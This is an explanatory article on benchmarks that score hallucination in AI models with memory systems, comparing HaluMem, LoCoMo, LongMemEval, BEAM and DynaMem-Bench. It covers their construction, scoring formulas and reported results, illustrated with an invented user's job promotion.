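# Hallucination benchmarks for assistants with memory: how stored facts, updates and refusals are scored and compared

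## How an assistant's memory works and how it goes wrong

A memory system is software that writes, changes and looks up an AI assistant's notes about a user. Most current assistants run on a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to the text it receives. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A developer who wants an assistant to remember a user's job, diet or health must therefore save that information outside the model and supply it again when it is relevant to a later question. Memory systems such as Mem0, MemOS, Zep, Supermemory and Memobase save this information mainly as short plain-text statements called memory points, each recording something like a job title or a preference.

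These notes can be wrong, and an assistant can also give a wrong answer from correct notes. Benchmarks for memory hallucination try to measure both problems. They consist of test conversations, a list of the memory points a system should store from them (the gold memories), and questions with known answers. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of this type that several later papers use, divides a memory system's work into four operations: extraction, updating, retrieval and question answering.

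### One promotion through four operations

Nadia, an invented user, tells her assistant in March that she is a research associate. In June she mentions her promotion to senior researcher. In September someone asks the assistant for her current job title.

Extraction turns a conversation into new memory points. In *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), an LLM receives the latest pair of messages, the ten preceding messages and a summary of the whole conversation, and returns a list of facts worth keeping. After the June conversation, that list should include "Nadia is a senior researcher". If extraction fails, the store may contain a different title, such as "lead researcher", or no record of the promotion. Extraction can also lose part of a fact. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who reports being deathly allergic to peanuts and whose stored note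 reads only "allergic to peanuts". The note is true but omits the severity, which matters for later advice about food.

Updating replaces or retires a memory point when the facts have changed. For each new fact, Mem0 looks up the ten most similar memory points and has the LLM choose one of four actions: add the fact, use it to amend an existing memory point, delete a memory point that it contradicts, or do nothing. In Nadia's case, the new title should replace the old one. If the model only adds the new title, the store holds both; if it does nothing, the store holds only the old one. *TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) found that when both the old and the revised version of a fact stayed in the store, 53% of a small open model's answers about revised facts contained the old value. A system can also wrongly reject a new fact that is compatible with an old one. Garg and colleagues describe a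 case where "Dan likes burgers" is rejected because the system already holds "Dan likes pizza". A correct update doesn't have to delete the outdated fact. One version of Mem0 marks it as invalid but keeps it, so that questions about the past can still be answered.

Retrieval selects the stored memory points that go to the model along with a question. Many systems score how close each memory point is in meaning to the question and pass on the closest five, ten or twenty. Retrieval typically fails when the correct memory point is stored but the search doesn't return it. For example, the model receives notes about Nadia's commute and her colleagues, but none about her title. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) measured the effect of changing the search method while keeping the stored material fixed. With raw conversation excerpts in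 the store, keyword search led to 59.2% correct answers. A search that combined keywords with similarity in meaning, and had an LLM re-rank the results, led to 81.1%.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the question and the retrieved notes. It can have "Nadia is a senior researcher" in its input and still reply "research associate". How often this happens seems to depend on what the model learned in training. Zhao and Wu tested five open models with a correct, updated note in the input. When a model had learned the outdated fact in training, it gave the outdated answer in 4.9% to 46.3% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. Those tests mostly concern public facts, though, and no model learns Nadia's job title in training. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations about people's daily lives. It answered about 4% to 8% of all questions wrongly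 despite having at least one relevant retrieved note. This lower range is probably the better guide for notes about private individuals, although it comes from a single model.

### Errors in the store and errors in the answer

A memory hallucination is a false, outdated or conflicting entry in the stored memory, such as "lead researcher", or "research associate" after June. Chen and colleagues also count missing memories and incorrect retrievals. The narrower definition is more practical because a tester can check for these entries by reading the stored memory before anyone asks a question.

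A fabrication is an answer that states something the conversations do not support. An omission is a failure to store, update or answer something when the system should have. Abstention means declining to answer because the needed information is missing, and it is often correct. In one MemFail test, the assistant receives an essay about Yuki Tanaka, who avoids shellfish because of an allergy, and is then asked whether Noah Brooks eats shellfish. It should reply that it has no information about Noah Brooks. "I don't know" is a correct abstention when the conversations lack the answer, as with Nadia's salary, which she never mentioned, but an omission when they contain it, as with her job title.

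It can be hard to tell whether an error arose in the store or in the answering step, because a fabricated answer may accurately repeat a false note. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined LoCoMo questions that a system answered although the conversation lacked the evidence. It traced 97.7% of these errors to the step that writes to memory, where unsupported or overgeneralized content had entered the store. Its procedure assigns each error to the earliest step that failed, so an answer based on an unsupported note counts as a writing failure even if the model should also have been more cautious. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) instead classes invented answers to questions that the conversation never addressed as failures of the answering step. A figure for "hallucinated answers" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also inspected the store.

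### What a single accuracy figure hides

Scoring an answer requires a judgment about meaning. Older measures count the words that an answer shares with the reference answer, so a wrong answer can score well. Chhikara and colleagues give the example of "Alice is born in July", which shares most of its words with the reference answer "Alice was born in March" but gets the month wrong. Researchers now commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against a reference answer. HaluMem uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge, which is given the question, the reference answer, the memory points needed to derive that answer, and the system's response. GPT-4o labels each response as correct, a hallucination or an omission. The hallucination label covers both answers that contradict the reference and answers that are made up. Because a judge's verdicts can vary between runs, Chhikara and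 colleagues ran theirs ten times and reported the average.

An end-to-end score uses only these final answers. For a test with *J* questions, Chen and colleagues define end-to-end accuracy as the share of answers that match the reference answers:

$$\text{end-to-end accuracy} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_J}{J}$$

Here $c_j$ equals 1 if the system's answer to question *j* matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not; where there is an LLM judge, it decides whether they match. The system's answer, $\hat{y}_j$, is itself the result of all four operations in sequence:

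$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{y}_j = A\left(R(\hat{M}, q_j),\, q_j\right)$$

Extraction *E* processes the dialogue *D*, and updating *U* turns the result into the store $\hat{M}$. Retrieval *R* picks notes for the question $q_j$, and the model *A* answers from them. The accuracy formula compares only the answer with a reference, so a score of 0 on question *j* could come from a fault in one or more of these four steps. A score of 1 does not rule out a fault, because if the store holds both of Nadia's titles, the model will still answer correctly whenever it happens to pick the newer one.

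Suppose two systems, A and B, each score 60% on ten questions about Nadia, and both wrongly give her old title, "research associate", as her current one. System A never recorded her promotion, so its developer needs to improve extraction. System B recorded the promotion but also kept the old title as current, and then retrieved the old one. Its developer needs to fix updating, because better extraction wouldn't help on this question.

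Real failures are spread over the steps in a similar way. Jiang and colleagues studied 467 wrong answers from a system that remembers images as well as text, and traced 394 of them to a source. Of those, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing to memory and 10% in updating it, so 62% started before the model began to answer.

Operation-level scoring gives extraction, updating and answering separate scores. In HaluMem, the tester feeds conversations to the system in chronological order and runs the checks after each session that has gold memories or questions attached. The judge compares the extracted memory points with the gold memories, the revised memory points with the correct revisions, and the answers with the reference answers. System A would lose points for extraction and System B for updating. *EvalMem* (2026), a later diagnostic framework, adds a separate check on retrieval. It also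 tests the answering model alone by giving it the complete correct evidence.

This approach requires access to the store. Zep has no function for listing everything it saved from a session, so Chen and colleagues could not score its extraction. The scores also depend on one another. A system cannot update a fact it never stored, and Chen and colleagues attribute the many missing updates in their results primarily to earlier gaps in extraction. HaluMem's question-answering score still reflects all the preceding operations, and the benchmark has no separate score for retrieval. Weak extraction also need not lead to weak answers. Yuan and colleagues found that raw conversation excerpts, with no extraction step, led to more correct answers than extracted facts did under all three search methods they tried. End-to-end accuracy remains the closer measure of what a user experiences, and the operation-level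 scores help explain it.

### The several meanings of "anti-hallucination accuracy"

Ha and colleagues report that their system, MemGuard, reaches 89.53% "anti-hallucination accuracy" on HaluMem. This score measures the truth of the memory points that the system extracted, not the share of its answers that are free of invention. In the same test, MemGuard answered 59.50% of the questions correctly, and the judge labeled 16.32% of its answers as hallucinations.

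The phrase could reasonably refer to at least four quantities. One involves distractor memories, which are false details that the assistant mentions in the test conversation and the user never confirms. In an example from HaluMem, the assistant refers to the user's friends as Linda and Mark, when they are Linda and Joseph. A system that stores Mark as a friend fails the test. False memory resistance (FMR) is the share of distractor memories that a system does not store.

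| Possible meaning | What the tester counts | Out of | Reported example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of stored notes | Extracted memory points that the dialogue supports | All extracted memory points | Mem0 on HaluMem: 60.86% |
| Resistance to false details (FMR) | Distractor memories that the system does not store | All distractor memories | Mem0 on HaluMem: 56.80% |
| Rate of wrong updates | Updates with false content | All updates that the system should have made | Mem0 on HaluMem: 0.45% (lower is better) |
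| Correct refusals | Unanswerable questions that the assistant declines | All unanswerable questions | MemGuard on LoCoMo: 75.11% |

The Mem0 figures come from the shorter of HaluMem's two datasets and show how widely these measures can differ for one system. Mem0's error rate for updates was only 0.45%, but it missed 74.02% of the updates it should have made. Memobase had the best FMR of the systems that Chen and colleagues could score on this dataset, at 80.78%, and the lowest score for the truth of its notes, at 32.29%. It also captured only 14.55% of the gold memories, and a system that stores little will store few distractors. A system that stored nothing and declined every question would have perfect FMR, no wrong updates and a perfect record of refusals.

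Refusals also vary with the underlying model. MemGuard scores 75.11% on unanswerable LoCoMo questions with GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind its HaluMem result, and 89.46% with GPT-4o-mini and a different judge. The 89.46% and the 89.53% for the truth of its notes measure different behavior on different benchmarks, although the figures are almost identical.

The label "memory accuracy" means different things in different papers. In HaluMem, memory accuracy covers every memory point that a system extracts, while target memory precision covers only those on subjects that also appear in the gold memories. Memobase has a memory accuracy of 32.29% and a target memory precision of 92.24%. *Beyond Static Summarization* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *NLPG* (2026), a paper on language agents that improve themselves, both list the 92.24% as memory accuracy. Comparing either paper's figure with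 HaluMem's memory accuracy would wrongly suggest that Memobase had improved by 60 percentage points.

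## Writing test conversations with a known correct memory

To score a memory system, a tester has to know what it should have stored. Real chat logs don't include that information, so someone would have to read every conversation, list the facts worth remembering and decide which later remarks replace earlier ones. Two careful readers would probably produce different lists. Benchmark designers therefore tend to decide on the facts first and then write conversations that reveal them. For Nadia, a tester would start with two dated entries, "research associate" from March and "senior researcher" from June, and then write the June conversation in which she mentions her promotion. The tester can work out the correct memory at any date from these entries.

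### HaluMem's six stages

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem this way in six stages, using LLMs for much of the writing. The first stage creates an invented user, or persona. Rules turn a random entry from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion personas derived from web data, into a structured profile, which GPT-4o checks and refines. The profile contains stable facts (such as name, birth date and education), facts that can change (job, health and relationships) and six to eight preferences in areas such as food, music or pets. One of these users, Martin Mark, is a 29-year-old director at a consulting firm who likes Labradors and dislikes snakes.

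The second stage produces a plan of how the user's life will change, which Chen and colleagues call a life skeleton. Each user has a life goal and a few related career events, and most changes in job, health or social status occur as part of those events. Preferences change separately, according to rules with set probabilities.

The third stage turns the plan into a dated sequence of events. An opening event introduces the user, career events make up the main story, and each daily event changes one preference. An event that changes something records the old state, the new state and the reason. In January 2026, for example, Martin spends time with a friend's golden retriever and comes to prefer that breed to Labradors. The benchmark therefore has both states and the date of the change before any dialogue exists.

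For each event, the fourth stage produces a summary of a conversation and the memory points that a system should take from the conversation. Each memory point has a text, a type (persona, event or relationship), a date and an importance score. If it replaces an earlier memory point, it also includes the earlier text, which the tester needs to check the update.

The fifth stage turns the summaries into full dialogues and adds the distractor memories, which resemble true memory points. An automatic step then compares every memory point with the finished dialogue and corrects any mismatch, because an LLM can drop or alter details as it writes.

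The last stage produces the questions. A program sets how many questions of each type an event receives. Every question comes with a reference answer, a difficulty level and the memory points that support the answer. Career events often span several conversations, and questions about such an event can draw on all of them.

### What HaluMem contains

HaluMem has 20 users and 14,948 memory points, about 750 per user. 9,116 of the memory points describe the user's identity, habits and tastes, 4,550 describe events and 1,282 describe relationships. The dataset has 3,122 updates and 2,648 distractor memories. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the total of 14,948 includes the distractors. If it does, only 12,300 memory points are true statements that a system should store.

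Some updates also add detail without making the earlier memory false. In one published example, the original memory point is that Martin is considering a new career for health reasons, and the update specifies his mental health. A system that kept both versions would hold a redundant entry, whereas a system that lists both of Nadia's job titles as current holds a false one. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,122 updates only add detail.

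The 3,467 questions fall into six types, illustrated here with Nadia:

- Basic fact recall (746 questions) requires a single stated fact, such as the name of her employer.
- Multi-hop inference (198) requires a combination of facts, such as how long she held her old job before the promotion.
- Dynamic update (180) requires the latest version of a fact that has changed, such as her current job title.
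- Memory boundary (828) concerns something the conversations never mention, such as her salary, and calls for abstention.
- Memory conflict (769) includes a false premise, such as a question about her work as a "lead researcher". The system should correct the premise and answer from the true facts.
- Generalization and application (746) requires a suggestion or judgment based on known preferences, such as a restaurant she might like.

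Memory boundary and memory conflict questions together make up 46% of HaluMem's questions, and dynamic update questions only 5%. A system's overall answer score therefore depends far more on how it handles missing or false information than on how it handles changes. The systems Chen and colleagues tested did comparatively well on the boundary and conflict questions and much worse on the update questions, so the overall average partly obscures their weakness with updates.

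Eight annotators spent ten days checking 700 sessions from the shorter of HaluMem's two datasets, 35 for each user and just over half of the total. They found that the dialogue supported 95.7% of the memory points and question-answer pairs. On scales from 0 to 10, the items averaged 9.58 for relevance and 9.45 for how well they matched their stated type. If the remaining 4.3% is typical of the whole dataset, roughly 640 memory points and 150 question-answer pairs are unsupported.

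The annotators checked only items already on the list and were not asked to search the dialogues for missing facts, so the 95.7% is not evidence that the list is complete. Gaps are likely, because an average session has about 22 exchanges and 11 memory points, and an LLM writing that much dialogue will often add details of its own. If Nadia mentions a sister in passing, a system may reasonably store the sister's name even though no gold memory covers it.

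### Padding the same facts to a million tokens

HaluMem comes in two lengths. In HaluMem-Medium, a user's conversations average about 160,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM processes. HaluMem-Long keeps the same users, memory points, distractors and questions, but adds unrelated talk that extends each history to about a million tokens. Chen and colleagues put some of this talk inside existing sessions and some in new sessions between them. The added talk consists of mathematics problems with solutions and factual questions with answers, such as who Thomas Edison was. Some of the factual questions and answers come from ELI5, a public dataset, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

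The two versions differ only in the padding, so any difference between a system's scores on them comes from the padding or from random variation between runs. The padding makes the text more than six times as long but adds only 78% more exchanges, so an added exchange averages about 720 tokens, compared with about 106 for an original one. The long, impersonal answers in the padding are probably easy to tell apart from talk about the user's life, so a system could do well by skipping them.

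HaluMem-Long mainly tests whether a system can find a fixed set of facts among irrelevant material. It does not test whether a system can manage a growing number of facts, although a real user who talked to an assistant for that long would reveal more about themselves. The padding includes a question about Thomas Edison. HaluMem treats the whole exchange as irrelevant, but a note that the user asked about Edison would be true, and some developers might want their system to keep it.

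### How LoCoMo, LongMemEval, BEAM and MemoryAgentBench differ

LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, is older and much shorter. LLMs wrote its conversations by playing two people, each with a persona and a timeline of life events, and human annotators corrected the result. The original set has 7,512 questions and 50 conversations of about 9,000 tokens each. Researchers now commonly use a set of ten conversations with 1,986 questions. Among these, *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) counts 321 questions about dates and durations, 96 hypothetical ones and 446 that the system should decline to answer. Most of the others are about what the speakers did, said or felt.

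Tanguturi found no LoCoMo question in which a later statement replaces an earlier one. His company, Kenotic Labs, publishes a competing benchmark, so he has an interest in finding such gaps. But Chen and colleagues also list LoCoMo as having no memory updates. A system that kept treating outdated notes as current would therefore probably lose no points on LoCoMo. LoCoMo also can't show whether a system remembers what an assistant told its user, because both speakers in its conversations are people.

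*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from questions instead of a life story. The researchers listed 164 user attributes, such as occupation, and had an LLM write background paragraphs about each and propose questions. Human experts filtered and rewrote the questions, and broke each answer into one or more short evidence statements. An LLM then wrote a separate conversation around each statement. The researchers edited these conversations by hand and placed them at random among unrelated ones. Each of the 500 questions has its own history, and the standard histories have about 115,000 tokens (LongMemEval-S) or 1.5 million (LongMemEval-M).

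LongMemEval includes questions about changed facts. In one example, the user mentions a family trip to Hawaii, later mentions one to Paris, and then asks where the most recent trip was. But the evidence statements cover only what the 500 questions require. A tester can use them to check whether a system finds the right passage, but not to count missing or invented notes, which would require a full list of gold memories. Only 30 questions are unanswerable, so a single answer changes the abstention score by more than three percentage points.

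Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, object to histories that join short sessions from different users, because the abrupt changes of topic make the relevant passage easy to separate from the rest. This objection also applies to the padding in HaluMem-Long. For their benchmark, BEAM, they had LLMs write 100 continuous conversations, each 128,000 to 10 million tokens long, on subjects including coding, mathematics, health, finance and personal life. Each conversation follows a plan with a storyline, a user profile, a network of relationships and a timeline. An LLM added points to each part of the plan to introduce a contradiction, a changed fact or a standing instruction from the user. The longest conversations needed ten connected plans, because a single plan could not cover so much text.

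BEAM asks 20 questions per conversation, two for each of ten abilities, including abstention, handling knowledge updates and noticing contradictions. An LLM drafted the questions and human reviewers selected the valid ones. Because the plan states which facts change, a tester could in principle derive a list of gold memories from it. The benchmark scores only the answers, and its 20 questions cover only a small part of a conversation that may run to millions of tokens.

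Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley made MemoryAgentBench largely from existing collections of long texts. They cut the texts into pieces and give the system one piece at a time, as if each were a turn in a conversation. The tasks include finding facts, learning a new skill from examples, understanding a whole text, and using the newer of two conflicting facts. They cover a broader range of abilities than HaluMem, but much of the material is unrelated to a user's life, and the scores are again based on the system's output rather than its stored notes.

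Tanguturi also raises a more general objection to LongMemEval and BEAM. A model that can read the entire history at once could answer the questions without any memory system, so a good score doesn't prove that the memory system works. This is correct in principle, but reading the entire history has not been reliable. Wu and colleagues report that the performance of the long-context models of the time fell by 30% to 60% on the 115,000-token histories, though later models may do better. Evaluators can address the objection by running a full-context baseline, in which the same model receives the whole conversation history and has no memory system, and comparing its score with that of the memory system.

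### Testing after each session or at the end

In LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM, the questions come after the whole history, whereas HaluMem's checks come after individual sessions. HaluMem therefore requires a memory system to have three functions: one that takes in dialogue, one that returns the memory points from a given session, and one that returns the notes relevant to a question.

Testing between sessions shows when an error began. Suppose an assistant misses Nadia's promotion in June but records it in August, when she mentions her new title again. A test after the June session would reveal the omission, but a test in September would find nothing wrong, even though the assistant had her title wrong for two months.

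The opposite error is harder to detect. A system may record the promotion correctly in June and then damage the note in July while merging it with another. HaluMem compares a session's gold memories with the store right after that session and does not routinely repeat the comparison later. The damage would appear only if a later question or update happened to involve Nadia's title. Asking some questions repeatedly, at several points in the history, would help testers catch this kind of error.

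Long histories also take time to process. Mem0 took about 46 hours to process the HaluMem-Medium conversations, and Supermemory took about four and a half. A developer who changes how a system extracts facts has to process the conversations again before retesting, so a small set may be more useful for everyday development.

### Synthetic and human text

All of these benchmarks contain a large amount of text written by LLMs, and they differ mainly in how much people revised it. LLM text is cheap, involves no private data and can be written to match a list of facts. Paying people to write the 30,073 exchanges in HaluMem-Medium alone would be expensive.

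The main disadvantage is that simulated users tend to state facts more plainly than real ones. In one HaluMem session, Martin tells the assistant about "my current role as a director at Huaxin Consulting". A real user would rarely repeat both title and employer to an assistant they talk to regularly. To try to avoid this problem in LongMemEval, Wu and colleagues instructed the simulated user to reveal facts indirectly, for instance by asking about car insurance instead of saying they had bought a car. Their human editors also rewrote many phrases, especially references to time, which LLMs often express too formally.

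An extraction step that works on Martin's sentence could easily miss the car, so HaluMem probably makes individual facts easier to recognize than they are in real use. But an average HaluMem-Medium session contains almost 11 memory points, which is likely more than most real conversations do. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because Chen and colleagues did not run the same systems on real conversations.

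Two annotators with a background in computer science rated the realism of BEAM's synthetic conversations at an average of 4.57 out of 5. Their ratings don't show that a memory system makes the same errors on these conversations as it would with real users. A developer who has permission to use real conversations could label a few dozen by hand and check whether the systems rank in the same order as on the synthetic ones.

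### Fixed transcripts and live conversations

In HaluMem, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM, the conversations are complete before the test begins. Every system receives the same words, which makes comparisons simple and lets other researchers repeat the test. But the system under test doesn't write the assistant's lines. If Nadia says she has "moved up at work", a good assistant might ask for her new title, but the system under test can't because the transcript is fixed.

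Fixed transcripts also can't show how a system's errors build on each other. HaluMem's distractors come from a script, but in use the assistant's false remarks could come from the system's faulty notes. The assistant might mention "Mark" because the store already contains him, and the system might then treat that remark as further evidence that Mark is a friend. A tester can observe this only if the system's own replies become part of the conversation.

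In live tests, a simulated user who responds naturally to each assistant will tell different assistants different things. One assistant might learn about the user's promotion while another might not, and their scores would not be comparable. Like the earlier benchmark AMemGym, DynaMem-Bench, the live benchmark in *EvalMem*, lets the tested assistant take part in the conversation, but it adds a procedure that gives every system the same facts.

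It is prepared in a similar way to HaluMem. Each of ten personas has five to eight variables, such as home city and means of commuting, and a schedule sets their values for ten sessions. The values stay the same for the first five sessions. In the sixth, the main variable changes. For example, the persona might move from Shanghai to Beijing. The seventh session adds a consequence of that change, such as a new way of getting to work, and the eighth and tenth may include smaller changes. For three of the ten personas, the main variable returns to its original value in the ninth session, which *EvalMem* calls a rollback.

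For each session, the schedule produces a must-expose set, the list of facts that are new or have just changed. All systems receive the same opening message. GPT-4o then plays the user and responds to whatever the assistant writes, while the software removes each fact from the list once the user has mentioned it. If any facts are left near the end of the session, the user states them outright. This happened in 11.6% of the 700 sessions (seven systems, each tested with ten personas and ten sessions per persona). A session's results count only if an automatic check afterwards confirms that every required fact came up.

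Testers ask the questions at the end of each session through a read-only channel, which prevents the system from writing anything to memory. Otherwise the questions could change the memory being tested. If a tester asked in July whether Nadia was still a research associate, the system might store the question as a fact about her, and that note could affect its answers about her for the rest of the test.

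DynaMem-Bench has 962 questions, counting repeats. About 100 questions recur in several sessions, making up 400 of the 962, and their correct answers change with the schedule. The repetition is necessary because a rollback can hide a missed update. Suppose Nadia gives up the senior post in October and returns to her old job. System A, which never recorded her promotion, would now give the correct title by luck. Only its September answer would show that it missed the promotion.

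The choice of simulated user appears to make little difference. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a smaller open model in that role, the average accuracy of the seven systems went from 60.8% to 60.7%, and no system's score changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. However, systems can still receive the same fact in different forms. One may receive news of a move in a passing remark, while another receives it in a closing message that lists all the leftover facts and is probably easier to extract from. The test also covers few facts per user, compared with HaluMem's roughly 750 memory points. Fixed transcripts are therefore better for measuring how completely a system stores the facts it is given, and live conversations are better for studying how it handles change when its own replies affect what comes next.

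### The benchmarks side by side

The table compares the benchmarks that consist entirely of conversations. "Directly" means the tester inspects the stored memory points rather than inferring their content from an answer.

| Benchmark | Length of one history | Questions | Unanswerable | Extraction scored directly? | Updates scored directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluMem-Medium | About 160,000 tokens | 3,467 | 23.9% | Yes | Yes |
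| HaluMem-Long | About 1 million tokens | The same 3,467 | 23.9% | Yes | Yes |
| LoCoMo (ten conversations) | About 9,000 tokens in the original set of 50 | 1,986 | 22.5% | No | No; no questions about updates |
| LongMemEval | About 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens | 500 | 6.0% | No | No; only through answers |
| BEAM | 128,000 to 10 million tokens | 2,000 | 10.0% | No | No; only through answers |
| DynaMem-Bench | Ten sessions of up to 20 user messages | 962 | 17.9% | Only for facts that a question requires | No separate score; repeated questions track changes |

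The entries for extraction and updates describe each benchmark's standard procedure, but *EvalMem* also inspects the stored memory for LoCoMo and LongMemEval questions. It searches the store for the facts each answer requires, which is possible because both datasets identify the passages that support their answers. The search finds missing and incorrect facts only if a question involves them.

The figures for unanswerable questions are not fully equivalent either. HaluMem's 23.9% includes only the memory boundary questions. Its memory conflict questions also contain false premises, but the conversations supply the correct information, so a system that declined to answer them would be wrong. In LongMemEval, the 30 unanswerable questions are false-premise questions. One is about how many fish are in a 30-gallon tank that the user never mentioned, and the expected reply points this out.

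## Scoring what the assistant stores

After each session with gold memories attached, HaluMem (Chen et al.) compares those memories with the memory points that the system extracted. The system may have missed some gold memories and may have added entries of its own, some of them true. HaluMem therefore uses several measures, which often rank systems differently.

Suppose Nadia's June conversations contain ten gold memories, including her promotion, and four distractor memories. System A extracts four memory points, which all match gold memories, but none records the promotion. System B extracts 20 memory points. Nine match gold memories, including the promotion, and three repeat distractors. The other eight record true details that no gold memory covers, such as her sister's name.

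### How the judge scores the two lists

The judge, GPT-4o, first takes the gold memories one at a time. For each, it sees everything the system extracted from the session. It gives 2 points if the extracted memory points fully state or imply the gold memory, 1 point if they cover part of it, and 0 if they don't mention it or get it entirely wrong. Memory recall is the share of gold memories that the system extracted correctly:

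$$\text{memory recall} = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{should}}}$$

System A's recall is 4/10, or 0.40, and System B's is 9/10, or 0.90.

Weighted recall takes account of each gold memory's importance, $w_i$, and gives half credit for partial matches:

$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1, 0.5 or 0, corresponding to the judge's 2, 1 or 0 points. If Nadia's promotion has an importance of 0.75 and her liking for green tea 0.25, a system that captures only the promotion has a recall of 0.50 and a weighted recall of 0.75.

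The judge then takes the extracted memory points one at a time and compares each with the dialogue and the gold memories. A memory point gets 2 points if these sources support every detail in it, 1 if they support only some, and 0 if they support none. Memory accuracy is the average score over all $N_{\text{extract}}$ extracted memory points, on the same scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{memory accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{N_{\text{extract}}}$$

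All of System A's memory points are true, so its accuracy is 1.00. System B has 17 true memory points out of 20. If the three distractors score 0, its accuracy is 0.85.

For each extracted memory point, the judge also decides whether all of its subjects appear in the gold memories. Those that pass form the target set, $M_T$, and target memory precision is their average score:

$$\text{target memory precision} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M_T} s_j}{|M_T|}$$

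A stored memory belongs to the target set if its subject matches that of a gold memory. "Nadia is a lead researcher" belongs because a gold memory gives her job title, even though the stored title is wrong. If System B's three distractors concern other subjects, such as a gym membership that the assistant mentions and Nadia ignores, both systems have a target precision of 1.00.

For FMR, $N_D$ is the number of distractors and $N_{\text{miss}}$ the number that the system did not store:

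$$\text{FMR} = \frac{N_{\text{miss}}}{N_D}$$

System A ignored all four, for an FMR of 1.00. System B ignored one, for an FMR of 0.25. Finally, F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and target precision, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{target memory precision} \times \text{memory recall}}{\text{target memory precision} + \text{memory recall}}$$

| Measure | System A | System B |
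|---|---|---|
| Memory recall | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Memory accuracy | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Target memory precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FMR | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

System A has better accuracy and FMR, and System B has better recall and F1. A developer of an assistant that suggests restaurants might prefer System B, because a false note would do little harm. For an assistant that gives advice about medication, three false notes about the user could be worse than six missing ones.

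Some of the judge's instructions affect these scores in ways the formulas don't show. If extracted memory points conflict, the judge bases the recall score on the best match. A system that stores both "senior researcher" and "lead researcher" therefore gets full recall for Nadia's title, and the error lowers only its accuracy and target precision. The judge also excludes a memory point from the target set if any of its facts concerns a subject outside the gold memories. "Nadia is a senior researcher and has a sister named Clara" counts toward recall but not target precision, so the way a system divides facts into memory points affects its score.

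The boundary between 0 and 1 point is also unclear. The main rubric gives 1 point to a partial match that lacks key information, but a later instruction gives 0 points when key elements are missing. A note that omits the severity of a peanut allergy could receive either score.

### Results on both datasets

The table shows the extraction results for the five systems that Chen and colleagues could score. Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that also stores links between people, places and other entities. On HaluMem-Long, MemOS's target precision and the other systems' F1 scores can be calculated from the remaining columns.

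| Dataset | System | Recall | Target precision | Accuracy | FMR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | MemOS | 74.07% | 86.25% | 59.55% | 44.94% | 79.70% |
| Medium | Mem0-Graph | 43.28% | 87.20% | 61.86% | 55.70% | 57.85% |
| Medium | Mem0 | 42.91% | 86.26% | 60.86% | 56.80% | 57.31% |
| Medium | Supermemory | 41.53% | 90.32% | 60.83% | 51.77% | 56.90% |
| Medium | Memobase | 14.55% | 92.24% | 32.29% | 80.78% | 25.13% |
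| Long | MemOS | 81.90% | 82.3% | 43.77% | 28.85% | 82.11% |
| Long | Supermemory | 53.02% | 85.82% | 29.71% | 36.86% | 65.55% |
| Long | Memobase | 6.18% | 88.56% | 25.61% | 85.39% | 11.55% |
| Long | Mem0 | 3.23% | 88.01% | 46.01% | 87.65% | 6.23% |
| Long | Mem0-Graph | 2.24% | 87.32% | 41.26% | 88.36% | 4.37% |

On HaluMem-Medium, every system except MemOS missed more than half of the gold memories. Such omissions can lower answer accuracy. When Yang and colleagues replaced raw conversation text with memory points extracted in a single pass, the text shrank from 157,000 tokens to about 12,800, and the share of correct answers fell from 74.13% to 50.66%.

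Weighted recall is much higher than plain recall. On HaluMem-Medium, Mem0 has a weighted recall of 65.03% and a plain recall of 42.91%. Chen and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that the systems give priority to important facts. But weighted recall also gives half credit for partial matches, which could explain the gap by itself. If every memory were equally important, Mem0 would still reach 65% by partly capturing another 44% or so of the gold memories. Reporting complete and partial matches separately at each level of importance would show whether a system favors important facts.

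Facts about the user's identity and preferences seem slightly easier to store than events or relationships. In a breakdown that combines extraction with updating, Mem0 correctly stored 33.74% of identity and preference memories, 29.69% of events and 27.77% of relationships on HaluMem-Medium. Supermemory's scores followed the same order, with a larger drop for relationships, to 20.67%.

The padding in HaluMem-Long had opposite effects on Mem0 and Supermemory. Mem0 extracted 16,291 memory points from the Medium conversations but only 2,433 from the Long ones, although both contain the same facts about the users. It processed the longer conversations in less than 12 hours, about a quarter of the time it needed for the shorter ones, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of memory points. A developer who saw such a drop in memory points should first check for a technical fault,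 such as the software cutting off long inputs. Supermemory went from 22,551 memory points to 77,134. Its recall rose by 11 percentage points, but its accuracy fell by half.

### Why FMR rewards a system that stores little

A system can score high on FMR, which measures resistance to false details, by storing very little. Mem0's FMR rose from 56.80% on HaluMem-Medium to 87.65% on HaluMem-Long, while its recall fell from 42.91% to 3.23%. It stored fewer distractors because it stored fewer facts of any kind. On HaluMem-Long, MemOS had a recall of 81.90% and captured about 25 times as many gold memories as Mem0, but its FMR was only 28.85%, so a ranking by FMR puts Mem0 far ahead. The order of the five systems by FMR on this dataset is the exact reverse of their order by recall.

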